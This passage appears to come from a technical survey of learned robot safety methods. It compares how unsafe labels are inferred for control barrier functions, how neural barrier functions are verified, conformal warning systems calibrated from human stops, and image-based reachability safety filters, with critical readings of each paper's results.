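Data are hardest to collect near the edge of the safe set, where a careful expert rarely goes. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2023) does not require dense data there, but accepts that the controller may break the specification by a limited amount. The robot is a flat shape that moves and turns among fixed obstacles. The map is known, so safe positions can be computed from the geometry. A neural controller first learns to copy 500 trajectories from a path planner, and these trajectories need not cover the whole space.

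The program then divides the safe positions and angles into cells, with smaller cells near the obstacles. For each cell, it bounds the controller's output and then the resulting motion to compute a box that must contain the robot's next state. Training adds a penalty for the part of each box outside the safe cells. As in the certified training of the previous section, the training examples are regions, so the guarantee does not depend on where the planner's data lie.

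If the penalty reaches zero, no step can take the robot out of the safe cells. Otherwise, the part that still extends outside the safe cells gives a proven limit on how far outside them one step can take the robot, and its position on the map shows where this could happen. The limit covers only a single step, so a robot that has already entered an unsafe state may go further into it on the next step. Vlantis and colleagues leave longer runs to future work.

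They tested three networks on a simulated rectangular robot with only three state variables in an H-shaped room. After 50 rounds of refining the cells and retraining, the boxes stuck out noticeably less, but they give no figure for the reduction. Dividing the space evenly would have taken at least 14,000 cells, while the adaptive division used 6,990 for one network and 5,536 for another.

### Three sources of unsafe labels

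*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares three ways to infer the missing labels when nobody has defined the unsafe set.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues developed the first method as a follow-up to the one above. It treats the edge of the demonstrated data as unsafe, so it needs no extra samples. For each recorded state, the program counts how many other states have it among their nearest neighbours. A low count suggests that the state is on the edge, and the program labels it unsafe even though the expert was there.

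Castañeda and colleagues train a network to predict how likely the expert demonstrator is to take each action in a given state. At every recorded state, their program picks actions the expert would be unlikely to take, briefly simulates them, and labels the resulting states as unsafe.

Yang and Sibai's own method infers the constraint that the expert was obeying. It requires a reference controller, which pursues the same goal as the expert but ignores safety. If the reference controller would drive straight through a place and the expert goes round it, the place is probably forbidden. The program finds such places in a loop:

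1. Run the reference controller, changing its actions as little as possible to avoid the states currently considered unsafe.
2. Train a network to output 1 on the states from these runs and −1 on the expert's states.
3. Treat the states where the output exceeds a threshold as unsafe, and repeat.

Finally, the program runs the reference controller unchanged, uses this network to label the states the controller visits, and trains the barrier function on them. Yang and Sibai adapted the method from one that learns from several tasks at once. An expert with a single task may avoid a place only because its goal is elsewhere, but a place that experts avoid in every task is more likely to be dangerous. Yang and Sibai report that Qadri and colleagues proved that, given demonstrations of several tasks, an ideal version of this procedure finds exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. Yang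 and Sibai describe how to extend their program to several tasks, but their experiments use one reference controller for each robot.

A one-dimensional robot with dynamics x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u shows how each method can go wrong. Suppose the robot fails when |x| > 2. It can recover from any state with |x| < 1, and the expert's recordings cover |x| ≤ 0.5.

- The edge method labels states near 0.5 unsafe, although the robot can return from them easily.
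- At 0.3, the expert pushes towards the goal. The undemonstrated opposite push leads to 0.43, which the second method labels unsafe. The expert passed through 0.43 in other runs, so training receives both labels for the same place.
- If the reference controller does nothing, the robot drifts outwards past 0.5. Constraint inference then labels everything beyond 0.5 unsafe, although the true limit is 1. It would find the right limit only if the expert also let the robot drift until just before 1.

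Yang and Sibai found similar errors in their pendulum experiment, where the pendulum had to stay within limits on its angle and speed. The edge method wrongly labelled states near the upright goal unsafe, and inferring labels from undemonstrated actions placed unsafe labels among the expert's safe states. Constraint inference correctly labelled most states beyond the limits as unsafe, along with states inside the limits from which the pendulum could no longer avoid crossing them. Yang and Sibai judged the labels from plots and did not count the errors, so they give no accuracy figure for any method.

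They measured how well the resulting barrier functions worked as safety filters. The table includes a barrier function trained on true labels for comparison.

| Source of unsafe labels | Pendulum: collisions | Pendulum: goal reached | Quadrotor: collisions | Quadrotor: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data | 5.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Undemonstrated actions | 2.8% | 97.2% | 65.7% | 2.8% |
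| Inferred constraint | 0.2% | 99.8% | 17.1% | 77.2% |
| True labels | 0.6% | 99.4% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

"Collision" means leaving the limits for the pendulum and hitting the ground for the quadrotor. The pendulum task is easy because more than a fifth of its starting area already counts as the goal. The difference between inferred and true labels on that task is within the variation between tests. On the quadrotor, which has six state variables, inferred labels led to eleven times as many collisions as true labels.

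In two other tasks, a point robot had to go round a circular obstacle and a fixed-speed car had to go round a square one. With labels from the edge of the data, the point robot never collided but reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs, because the program had labelled part of the expert's route unsafe. The car collided in 69.3% of runs with the same labels. With the inferred constraint, the point robot reached its goal in 80.6% of runs without a collision, and the car collided in 1.8%.

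Yang and Sibai expect contradictory labels from undemonstrated actions to cause fewer problems in higher dimensions, where the expert's states lie further apart. The quadrotor's 65.7% collision rate suggests that its collisions have another cause. With the inferred constraint, the quadrotor's collision rate was 17.1%, partly because of a shortcut that picks safe actions from a coarse grid during training. Without the shortcut, the rate fell to 9.3% and training took about a quarter longer.

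The comparison favours constraint inference in two ways. Yang and Sibai generated the demonstrations by adding a safety filter to the same reference controller that they gave to their method, so its main assumption was exactly true. The other two methods do not use a reference controller. The results also depend heavily on the threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. Choosing it by the collision rate, for example, requires someone to recognise collisions, which is part of the knowledge the method is supposed to replace.

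### Learning the barrier while imitating

All three methods require the expert's actions or a reference controller. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use only the states that the expert visited. They build on adversarial imitation, in which one network (the discriminator) learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner tries to behave so that the discriminator cannot tell them apart. Their discriminator scores each step from a state s to the next state s′ by the barrier condition itself:

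h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s).

Training raises this score on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's. It also pushes h above zero at the expert's states and below zero at the learner's, and it penalises steep slopes. The learner earns a reward for high-scoring steps, so it learns to avoid steps on which h falls quickly.

The program generates the labels automatically, but they are crude because it counts everything the learner does as unsafe. Once the learner imitates the expert well, the same states are labelled both safe and unsafe. Only states that the learner reaches but the expert never does are consistently labelled unsafe. These can include states on safe routes that the expert happened not to take, and Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the method becomes too cautious when the demonstrations cover only a few of the possible strategies.

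The learner trained in a simulated maze with randomly placed walls and was tested with a new wall in the centre. With the barrier, none of the three imitation algorithms had any collisions. Without it, two of them collided in 20.5% and 12.3% of runs, while the third still had no collisions.

They then tested two of the algorithms, GAIL and MPAIL, on a physical one-tenth-scale car, with five runs in each of four obstacle layouts. GAIL trains a controller by trial and error, while MPAIL plans ahead using a model of the car.

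| Algorithm | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A controller with no collisions in 20 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. GAIL with the barrier hardly ever reached its destination, so its lack of collisions is of little practical use.

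The expert data for the real car came from a room without obstacles, yet h was negative at obstacles. This is probably because h takes as input the car's position and whether an obstacle occupies the spot directly beneath it. The expert was never on an occupied spot, while the learner often was during its simulated crashes, so the network could learn that occupied spots are bad wherever they are. The occupancy input amounts to a collision sensor, and a task like avoiding tailgating has no such sensor.

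### Two kinds of counterexample

When the safe set is known, a verifier can find the states that training has got wrong, and nobody has to guess where the unsafe examples should go. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, do this for robots that move in discrete steps and may be pushed off course by up to a distance w at each step. At every state x with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed action u has to satisfy

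h(f(x, u)) − h(x) + γh(x) ≥ L_h·w,

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. A push of size w can lower h by at most L_h·w, so the margin on the right absorbs it.

The verifier first looks for a state that is outside the safe set but has h ≥ 0. Such a state goes into the unsafe training set, where training pushes h below zero. If there is none, the verifier looks for a state with h ≥ 0 where no allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. This state still goes into the safe training set.

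The reason is that "safe" in this training set means only that the state itself breaks no rule. Training can then repair the violation either by reshaping h until some action works or by lowering h below zero at that state, which leaves it out of the certified set. An unsafe label would allow only the second repair. For the one-dimensional robot with a safe set of |x| ≤ 2, training has to leave out 1.5, because no action from there can save the robot. But it may be able to keep 0.8, which an unsafe label would have permanently excluded. The loss also discourages leaving out states from which the robot could step into the certified set, which makes that set larger.

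The verifier checks the condition using branch-and-bound. It finds the best action at the midpoint of each box and tries to prove that this action works throughout the box. If a box reaches the minimum size without a proof, the verifier returns its midpoint as a counterexample, which may be a false alarm, as in Wang's method.

The loop stops with a proof when the verifier finds neither kind of counterexample, or without one when a time limit runs out. In each round, training continues until the loss is exactly zero on all samples, restarting from new random values if it takes too long. Every candidate that reaches the verifier therefore handles all earlier counterexamples, as in program synthesis.

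Shakhesi and colleagues can require zero loss partly because their h is a quadratic polynomial, not a network. They train a neural controller alongside h to supply actions, then discard it. On a laptop, the loop took about 8 minutes for a two-variable system and 12 minutes for a cart with a pole. The coefficients they report give a certified set that covers about 35% of the safe set in the first case and 63% in the second. The cart with a pole has four variables, but the safe set and h involve only the pole's angle and angular speed, so the proof doesn't limit how far the cart travels. As with Wang's method, verification time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

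### Verifying neural barrier functions

A neural h can describe more complicated safe sets than a quadratic one, but it is harder to verify because the barrier condition contains the network's gradient as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear bounds used by alpha-beta-CROWN to the gradient, which the chain rule expresses as a product of matrices, one per layer. The verifier bounds each product of two bounded quantities above and below by linear functions, and does the same for the product of the gradient and the robot's motion. Its branch-and-bound procedure splits the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, instead of boxes.

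The table shows six trained networks, each for a different system with two to four variables. The team ran the solver dReal on the same networks where it could handle the problem.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear bounds | Pieces examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 seconds | 1,432 | 11 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 seconds | 3,554 | 30 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 25 seconds | 25,446 | timed out |
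| 128, 256, 128 | 2.4 minutes | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 seconds | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 36 minutes | 3.0 million | not applicable |

All six proofs covered the whole state space and ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card. Such proofs are therefore feasible for networks with several hundred neurons if the system has few variables. The slowest proof was for one of the smaller networks, so network size is not the main obstacle.

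Vertovec and colleagues trained all these networks on labels from a known safe set. Nobody has reported running a verifier like this on a neural barrier function trained on inferred labels. It would be feasible for Yang and Sibai's pendulum and point robot, which have only two variables each. Their collision rates don't predict whether verification would succeed, because a run that ends in a collision may have started outside the certified set. Even correct labels would not guarantee a proof.

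With inferred labels, such a proof would show that the robot can stay in the certified set, but not that the set excludes every unsafe state. The verifier has no independent definition of the unsafe states, so it cannot check that h is negative at all of them. This matters little if the labels only mistake safe states for unsafe ones, as in Robey's ring. If they also mistake unsafe states for safe ones, the verifier may correctly prove that the robot can stay for ever in a set that contains failures. A counterexample loop would not catch the mistake, because it needs a definition of the unsafe set to find the first of Shakhesi's two kinds of counterexample.

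## A quadcopter warning system built from a few human stops

Unsafe labels inferred from safe recordings can be wrong in ways that no verifier would detect. A person watching the robot can supply labels directly instead. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch simulated runs of a finished controller and stop any run that starts to look unsafe. The person doesn't have to define danger, take over the controls or demonstrate a better action.

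When a person stops a run, the state at that moment becomes the run's only unsafe label. States from runs that nobody stops serve as safe examples. The labels are used to build a separate warning system, not to retrain the controller. The engineer chooses in advance what share of future errors the warning system may miss.

### From distances to an alarm threshold

The warning system compares the robot's current state x with the N recorded stops x₁, …, x_N. Its score is the distance to the nearest stop,

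s(x) = minᵢ d(xᵢ, x),

where d can be any measure of how different two states are. The alarm goes off when s(x) ≤ r. With ordinary distance, the alarm region is a set of balls of radius r, one around each stop.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks, supplies the threshold r. If a future error comes from the same distribution as the N earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. For a permitted miss rate ε, the program measures the distance from each stop to the nearest other stop and sorts these N distances from smallest to largest. It then sets r to the distance at position

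k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

A new error then falls in the alarm region with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and a person has stopped it at positions 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1. The distances from each stop to its nearest neighbour are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. For a miss rate of 40%, k is 3 and r is 0.3, so the alarm region runs from 0.7 to 2.4. For 20%, k is 4 and r is 0.6, and the region widens to run from 0.4 to 2.7. Any lower miss rate would need a fifth distance, and there are only four.

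The guarantee also holds for whole runs, because the system misses an error only if the alarm never sounds during the run, including at the final state. But an alarm at the moment of the error counts as a success, so the guarantee does not ensure any advance warning. A cautious person can provide some by stopping runs early. A follow-up for test pilots, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025), labels the state 0.25 seconds before a simulated aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. It used 50 unsafe runs, labelled by a formula instead of a person, and the average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε.

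Distance to the stops alone can trigger alarms in safe places nearby. A second version of the score also uses the safe states yⱼ:

s(x) = minᵢ ‖xᵢ − x‖² − minⱼ ‖yⱼ − x‖².

The calibration still ranks only the stops, so the guarantee on misses is the same. The alarm region is now made of flat-sided shapes and covers less of the area where the robot is safe.

### Using every stop twice

Engineers usually train a classifier on some examples and calibrate its threshold on others, because a classifier tends to do better on examples it has already seen. With 25 stops, setting aside 10 for calibration leaves 15 for training, and the lowest miss rate calibration can guarantee is 1/11, or 9%. Feldman and colleagues use all 25 for both purposes, which lowers the smallest miss rate they can guarantee to 1/26, or 3.8%.

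This works because the program compares each stop only with the others, just as it will compare a new error with the recorded stops. An exact ranking would also count the new error as a possible neighbour of each recorded stop, which could only shorten the recorded stops' distances. The program leaves the new error out, so r can be too large but never too small. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with the first version of the score and no tied distances, the average share of errors flagged exceeds 1 − ε by at most 2/(N + 1).

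### The number of runs to watch

Position k cannot exceed N, so a miss rate of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 stops. The person also has to watch the runs that need no stop, and there are more of these when the controller fails less often. The table gives the average number of runs needed to collect the minimum number of stops. The first two failure rates come from Feldman's experiments, and the third is hypothetical.

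| Miss rate | Stops needed | Runs, if 52% fail | Runs, if 22.5% fail | Runs, if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17 | 40 | 900 |
| 5% | 19 | 37 | 84 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 190 | 440 | 9,900 |

At 25 seconds per run, the 1,900 runs would take 13 hours to watch.

A less sensitive alarm is enough for a controller that rarely fails, though. If a share β of runs end in an error, at most a share εβ end in an error without warning. To keep this share within a target η, the engineer can set ε = η/β, and collecting enough stops then takes about 1/η − 1/β runs. For a target of one in a thousand, that is 998 runs if the controller fails half the time and 900 if it fails 1% of the time, so the number of runs depends mainly on the target. The minimum number of stops does not grow with the number of state variables, unlike the number of demonstrations needed for the dense coverage that Robey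 and colleagues require.

With 19 stops, the minimum for a 5% miss rate, r is the largest of the 19 distances, so a single isolated stop can enlarge every ball and cause many false alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a known measure of safety to calibrate warnings for drivers and for a grasping robot. They found that about 30 unsafe examples were enough for a 5% miss rate with few false alarms.

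Calibrating on successful runs is easier, but it limits false alarms rather than missed failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of successful runs to limit its detector's false alarm rate. In tests, the detector caught 95.6% of failures from the wrist camera's images and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that calibrating on successes alone cannot guarantee that a detector will catch failures.

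### An average and a proof

The miss rate ε is an average over many hypothetical repetitions, each with a new set of stops and a new error, so a particular set of stops may give a higher miss rate. For example, if an engineer calibrates a fixed score on 19 separate examples and sets the threshold at the largest score, the chance that the finished system misses more than 5% of errors is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

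Being 95% sure of a miss rate below 5% takes more labels. Luo and colleagues require ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ and ε both at 0.05, that is about 600. But if the engineer sets the threshold at the largest score, 59 examples are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

Luo and colleagues consider the average guarantee adequate for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because the guarantee allows misses to occur together.

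A proof covers every state in its region, whereas a warning system with a 5% miss rate may miss 50 of every 1,000 errors, and all 50 could be of the same kind. However, the warning system needs neither a model of the robot's motion nor a formula for danger, and it can work from camera images. It does not make the controller easier to verify, because it leaves the controller unchanged.

### Two simulated quadcopters

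The first simulated quadcopter has nine state variables and a model-predictive controller that does not know about four obstacles in the room. It crashed in 52% of runs. The simulator, rather than a person, stopped a run when the quadcopter crashed. Feldman and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, each time collecting 25 crashes, building the warning system and testing it on 500 runs. On average, the share of runs that crashed without warning stayed within the guaranteed limit.

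False alarms have no such limit, and Feldman and colleagues plot them as curves without stating the rates. The score that uses both stops and safe states gave fewer false alarms than distance to the stops alone. Distance to the safe states alone did badly, because a new run can start far from any recorded run and still be safe. A random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe examples did about as well as the combined score. Neural networks and support vector machines did worse with so few examples.

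A neural controller flies the second quadcopter through a gate using camera images, its own recent actions and partial information about the quadcopter's state. Feldman and colleagues simulated the flights in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real room. One of them watched 200 replayed runs and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through the gate. Each image contains 7,500 numbers, which the program compresses to 400 before measuring distances. It learns the compression from safe runs only, so all the stops remain available for calibration.

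The team repeated the test 20 times, each time building the system from 30 stops and 100 safe runs and testing it on the remaining runs. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε for every type of compression. Simple statistical compression gave fewer false alarms than either a neural network trained on the safe runs or CLIP, a large network already trained on other images. Each test contained only 15 unsafe runs, so one miss changed the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points. All the runs came from one controller in one room.

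### When future errors change

The guarantee assumes that future errors come from the same distribution as the recorded stops. To test this, Feldman and colleagues changed how often the first quadcopter started in each half of the room, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. When the 25 recorded crashes came from both halves, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5%. When they came from only one half, the miss rate rose sharply as more test runs started in the other half.

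The proven guarantee weakens much faster than the measured performance. When the split changes from 25:75 to even, the theorem guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 47%.

A controller that reacts to the warnings can also change the errors. If it treats the alarm region as an obstacle and never enters it, it can only fail outside the region, where there is no warning. In simulation with ε = 10%, treating the region as an obstacle lowered the collision rate from 52% to 32%, and the remaining collisions clustered at the corners of obstacles.

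Feldman and colleagues therefore leave the original controller in charge until its planned path enters the alarm region. A backup controller then steers towards the nearest recorded safe run. The guarantee still applies up to the first alarm, but it doesn't ensure that the backup will succeed. In 50 runs, the collision rate fell to 14%. It should have been at most about 5% if every warning had prevented a crash. In a larger test, with 500 runs for each value of ε, the results were close to this estimate.

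*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, contains a more extreme example. A robot on a line must keep its position x at zero or above. Its model predicts ẋ = u, but the robot actually follows ẋ = −(1 + x)u. During calibration, it always receives the command u = −0.3, which moves it away from danger, so every run is safe. The team uses conformal prediction to compute a margin for the model's error, then uses that margin in a controller based on a barrier function. To compensate for the possible error, the controller commands a strong push towards larger x. The real robot moves the other way and becomes unsafe from almost every starting position. The margin was correct for the calibration runs, but the new commands cause larger errors in the model.

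One remedy is to collect new runs after each update and recalibrate. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) also adds a margin for how much the next update could change the outcome. Computing this margin requires limits on how strongly the robot and its surroundings respond to different actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe controller to limit how far a new one may depart from it.

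Counterexample-guided training has the same problem. If engineers retrained a controller on its recorded stops, those stops would no longer represent the retrained controller's errors. A person would have to watch new runs after the final round of training to restore the original guarantee.

### Flights in a real room

For the hardware test, Feldman and colleagues started with an MPC that already had basic obstacle avoidance. One of them watched 100 simulated runs and stopped 52 because the quadcopter flew too close to a table or gate, under a gate, or through a ladder. The team wanted at most 5% of runs to fail, so they set ε to 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%.

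They then flew the real quadcopter 30 times with the backup in place, five times on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table, went around the ladder and did not get stuck near the gate, where the original controller had got stuck in simulation. It occasionally entered the alarm region, which the team attribute to differences between the simulator and the real quadcopter.

The team did not fly the original controller for comparison and reported neither a failure rate nor a false-alarm rate for the real flights. Even 30 flights without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10% at the 95% confidence level, so this test could not have confirmed the 5% target.

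### Labellers who disagree

The warning system learns one person's idea of danger, and its miss rate counts only errors that this person would have stopped. Some errors are hard to see. *SafeStage* (2026) compared human labels on 240 videos of simulated robot arms with automatic safety checks. The two mostly agreed, but according to the study, people may overlook brief contacts and small violations of a safe distance.

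The timing of a stop matters too, because it determines which state is labelled unsafe. In *RoboGaze* (2026), people watched computer-generated robot videos and marked what failed and when. These failures were often brief, such as a hand passing through a cup for a fraction of a second. A person reacting to something that short may stop the run too late and label the wrong state.

When two people label the runs, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate alarm region for each and checking what share of the other person's stops it contains. If both regions contain about the intended share, the engineer can pool the data. If they don't, pooling can hide a poor result for one person. For example, if one person accounts for 80% of the errors and the other for 20%, a system that catches all of the first person's errors and half of the second's misses only 10% of errors overall.

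The alternative is to keep both regions and sound the alarm in either. This preserves the guarantee for each person, but a 5% miss rate requires 19 stops from each, and the larger combined region can cause more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues did not test any of this with two people, since one author supplied the human labels in each experiment.

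## A robot arm's safety filter trained on images marked as failures

Feldman's observers had to judge when a run was about to go wrong. It is easier to recognise a failure that has already happened. A person can mark a photo as showing spilled sweets without having a formula for a spill, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such marks to give earlier warnings. Their robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, and a safety filter intervenes when a command would make a spill unavoidable.

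### From visible failures to earlier warnings

The method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out which states lead to failure whatever the robot does. Let ℓ(s) be negative if the state s is a failure and positive otherwise. The safety value V(s) is the lowest ℓ that the robot encounters from s onwards if it always takes the best available action. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

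V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after the action a. Because of the minimum, a run that fails at any point counts as a failure, however well it goes afterwards. If V(s) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. The action that achieves the maximum is the safest one available, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover.

The one-dimensional robot x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u shows how the dynamics spread warnings from labelled failures to states where failure is unavoidable. Suppose the robot fails when |x| > 2, and the labels set ℓ to −1 there and to 1 everywhere else. A program can start with V = ℓ and apply the equation repeatedly to update V. After one update, V is also −1 where |x| is between 1.91 and 2, because even full force cannot keep the robot from passing 2 on the next step. After two updates the boundary is at 1.83, and after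 n updates it is at 1 + 1/1.1ⁿ, which approaches 1, the recovery limit from the earlier sections.

The equation has other solutions too. For example, V = −1 everywhere satisfies it, which would mean that every state leads to failure. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a version with a discount factor γ slightly below 1,

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) },

which has only one solution. With the labels above, an unavoidable failure n steps away gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. They set γ to 0.9999, so V is still negative more than 6,900 steps before the failure.

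### A world model and a failure classifier

For the bag of sweets, the robot has camera images but not the state s or the function f, so a world model learned from recordings replaces both. An encoder network turns the images into a list of numbers called the latent z, and a transition network predicts the next latent from recent latents and actions. For the real arm, the encoder is DINOv2, an image network already trained on large image collections. The team trained only the transition network on the arm's own recordings. This training needs no labels.

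The labels train a small classifier ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Its loss is

average over safe images of ReLU(δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of ReLU(δ + ℓ(z)).

The positive margin δ rules out the trivial answer ℓ = 0. The program then solves the Bellman equation with z in place of s and the transition network in place of f. Because z contains too many numbers for an exact solution, one network approximates V and another learns the safest action, by trial and error inside the world model. The robot therefore doesn't have to spill any more sweets during this training. In use, the filter predicts the latent that each proposed command would lead to. If V for that latent is 0.3 or less, the filter executes the safest action instead.

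Nakamura and colleagues checked the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, where they could compute the correct V on a grid. The V learned from images had the correct sign for 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for the V learned from the car's exact position and heading. They also started the car from 250 states where a collision was avoidable. The car avoided it in 240 cases using the actions learned from images, and in 246 using those learned from the exact state.

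In another simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

### Spilled sweets with and without the filter

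For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which an operator lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 in which the operator spilled sweets. The lead author labelled each run by finding the frame where the failure began. Earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as failures. Labelling took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per run.

The team first tested the filter with a human operator controlling the arm remotely. Without the filter, the operator could grab the bag by its closed end, pull it up sharply and spill the sweets, but with the filter on, the arm did not follow that pull. The filter also slowed the operator down when they swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when they lifted it by the open end. The team gave no counts for these tests.

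They counted spills for two neural controllers, each trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. The weak controller had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag. The strong one had learned to grasp the bag in the middle. The same filter worked with both.

| Controller | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
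| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The spills were also smaller. On its own, the weak controller often lost about 85% of the Skittles. With the filter, three of its four spills lost a single Skittle, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The filter was tested with this controller in only 15 runs, so the true spill rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Nakamura and colleagues do not report how often the weak controller still lifted the bag, so some of the improvement may come from the filter preventing lifts.

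Finally, they replayed a sequence of commands known to cause a spill, using bags and backgrounds not in the training data. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The team suggest that the encoder recognises all of these as similar bags, but the transition network has only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

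### Situations missing from the recordings

Gaps in the data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the simulated car's data, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car. That error reduces performance but not safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the more dangerous error, in which the filter treats unsafe states as safe. Its simulated car has to avoid two areas, but the training data contain no runs that enter one of them. When the world model predicts a drive into that area, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place, so the Bellman equation counts the drive as safe.

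Checking whether a predicted image looks unusual does not solve this problem, because the false prediction looks like an ordinary safe scene. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the step that led to it is familiar. They train five or ten additional networks on the same recordings, each of which predicts a range of possible next latents. The uncertainty u is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

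where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If the outcome really is random, the networks all predict the same wide range and u is close to zero. If the recordings contain nothing similar, the networks tend to disagree, which makes u large.

The new failure margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }, with κ > 0,

so a step counts as a failure if the classifier reports one or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The Bellman equation then also warns about states from which the robot cannot avoid unfamiliar territory. The team set ε by conformal calibration on held-out recordings, which limits false alarms but not missed warnings.

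In one test, the car's training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The new filter still correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the team raised the filter's threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

They then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 starting positions.

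| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure labels only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Failure labels and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained without any failures used an uncertainty check to detect unfamiliar steps, and it did about as well as the one trained on labelled failures without that check. This suggests that the check can replace some failure labels. Using both prevented more failures, but the filter replaced more than a third of the controller's actions. A simpler uncertainty measure, which does not separate randomness from missing data, lowered the failure rate slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

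The team trained the filter on 720 runs of a real arm playing Jenga, including 90 in which the tower collapsed. They then replayed 50 command sequences that had brought the tower down, and fewer towers collapsed with the uncertainty check than without it. They also describe an extension that stops the arm and requests help if even the safest action leads somewhere unfamiliar. These measures still miss some wrong predictions, because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake.

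### One image per rule

A filter trained on spills covers only spills, and each new rule needs new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define a failure with a single image at run time, such as one showing sweets swept where they should not be. The filter's failure margin depends on how similar the current latent is to the latent of that image. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the failure to avoid, so the filter learns to handle many rules.

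The world model's latents are a poor basis for judging similarity, so another network has to be trained to detect the differences that matter. In the simulated car task, the filter accepted 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8.2% with it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle accepted 4.1%, but the tests differed because Agrawal and colleagues averaged their own filter's results over 50 different constraint images.

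The researchers tested a real arm that swept chocolates across a table by replaying 30 sweeps aimed at the forbidden places. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. A separate test used a forbidden place that lay between two places on which fixed filters had been trained. None of the fixed filters detected the danger, but the adaptable filter did.

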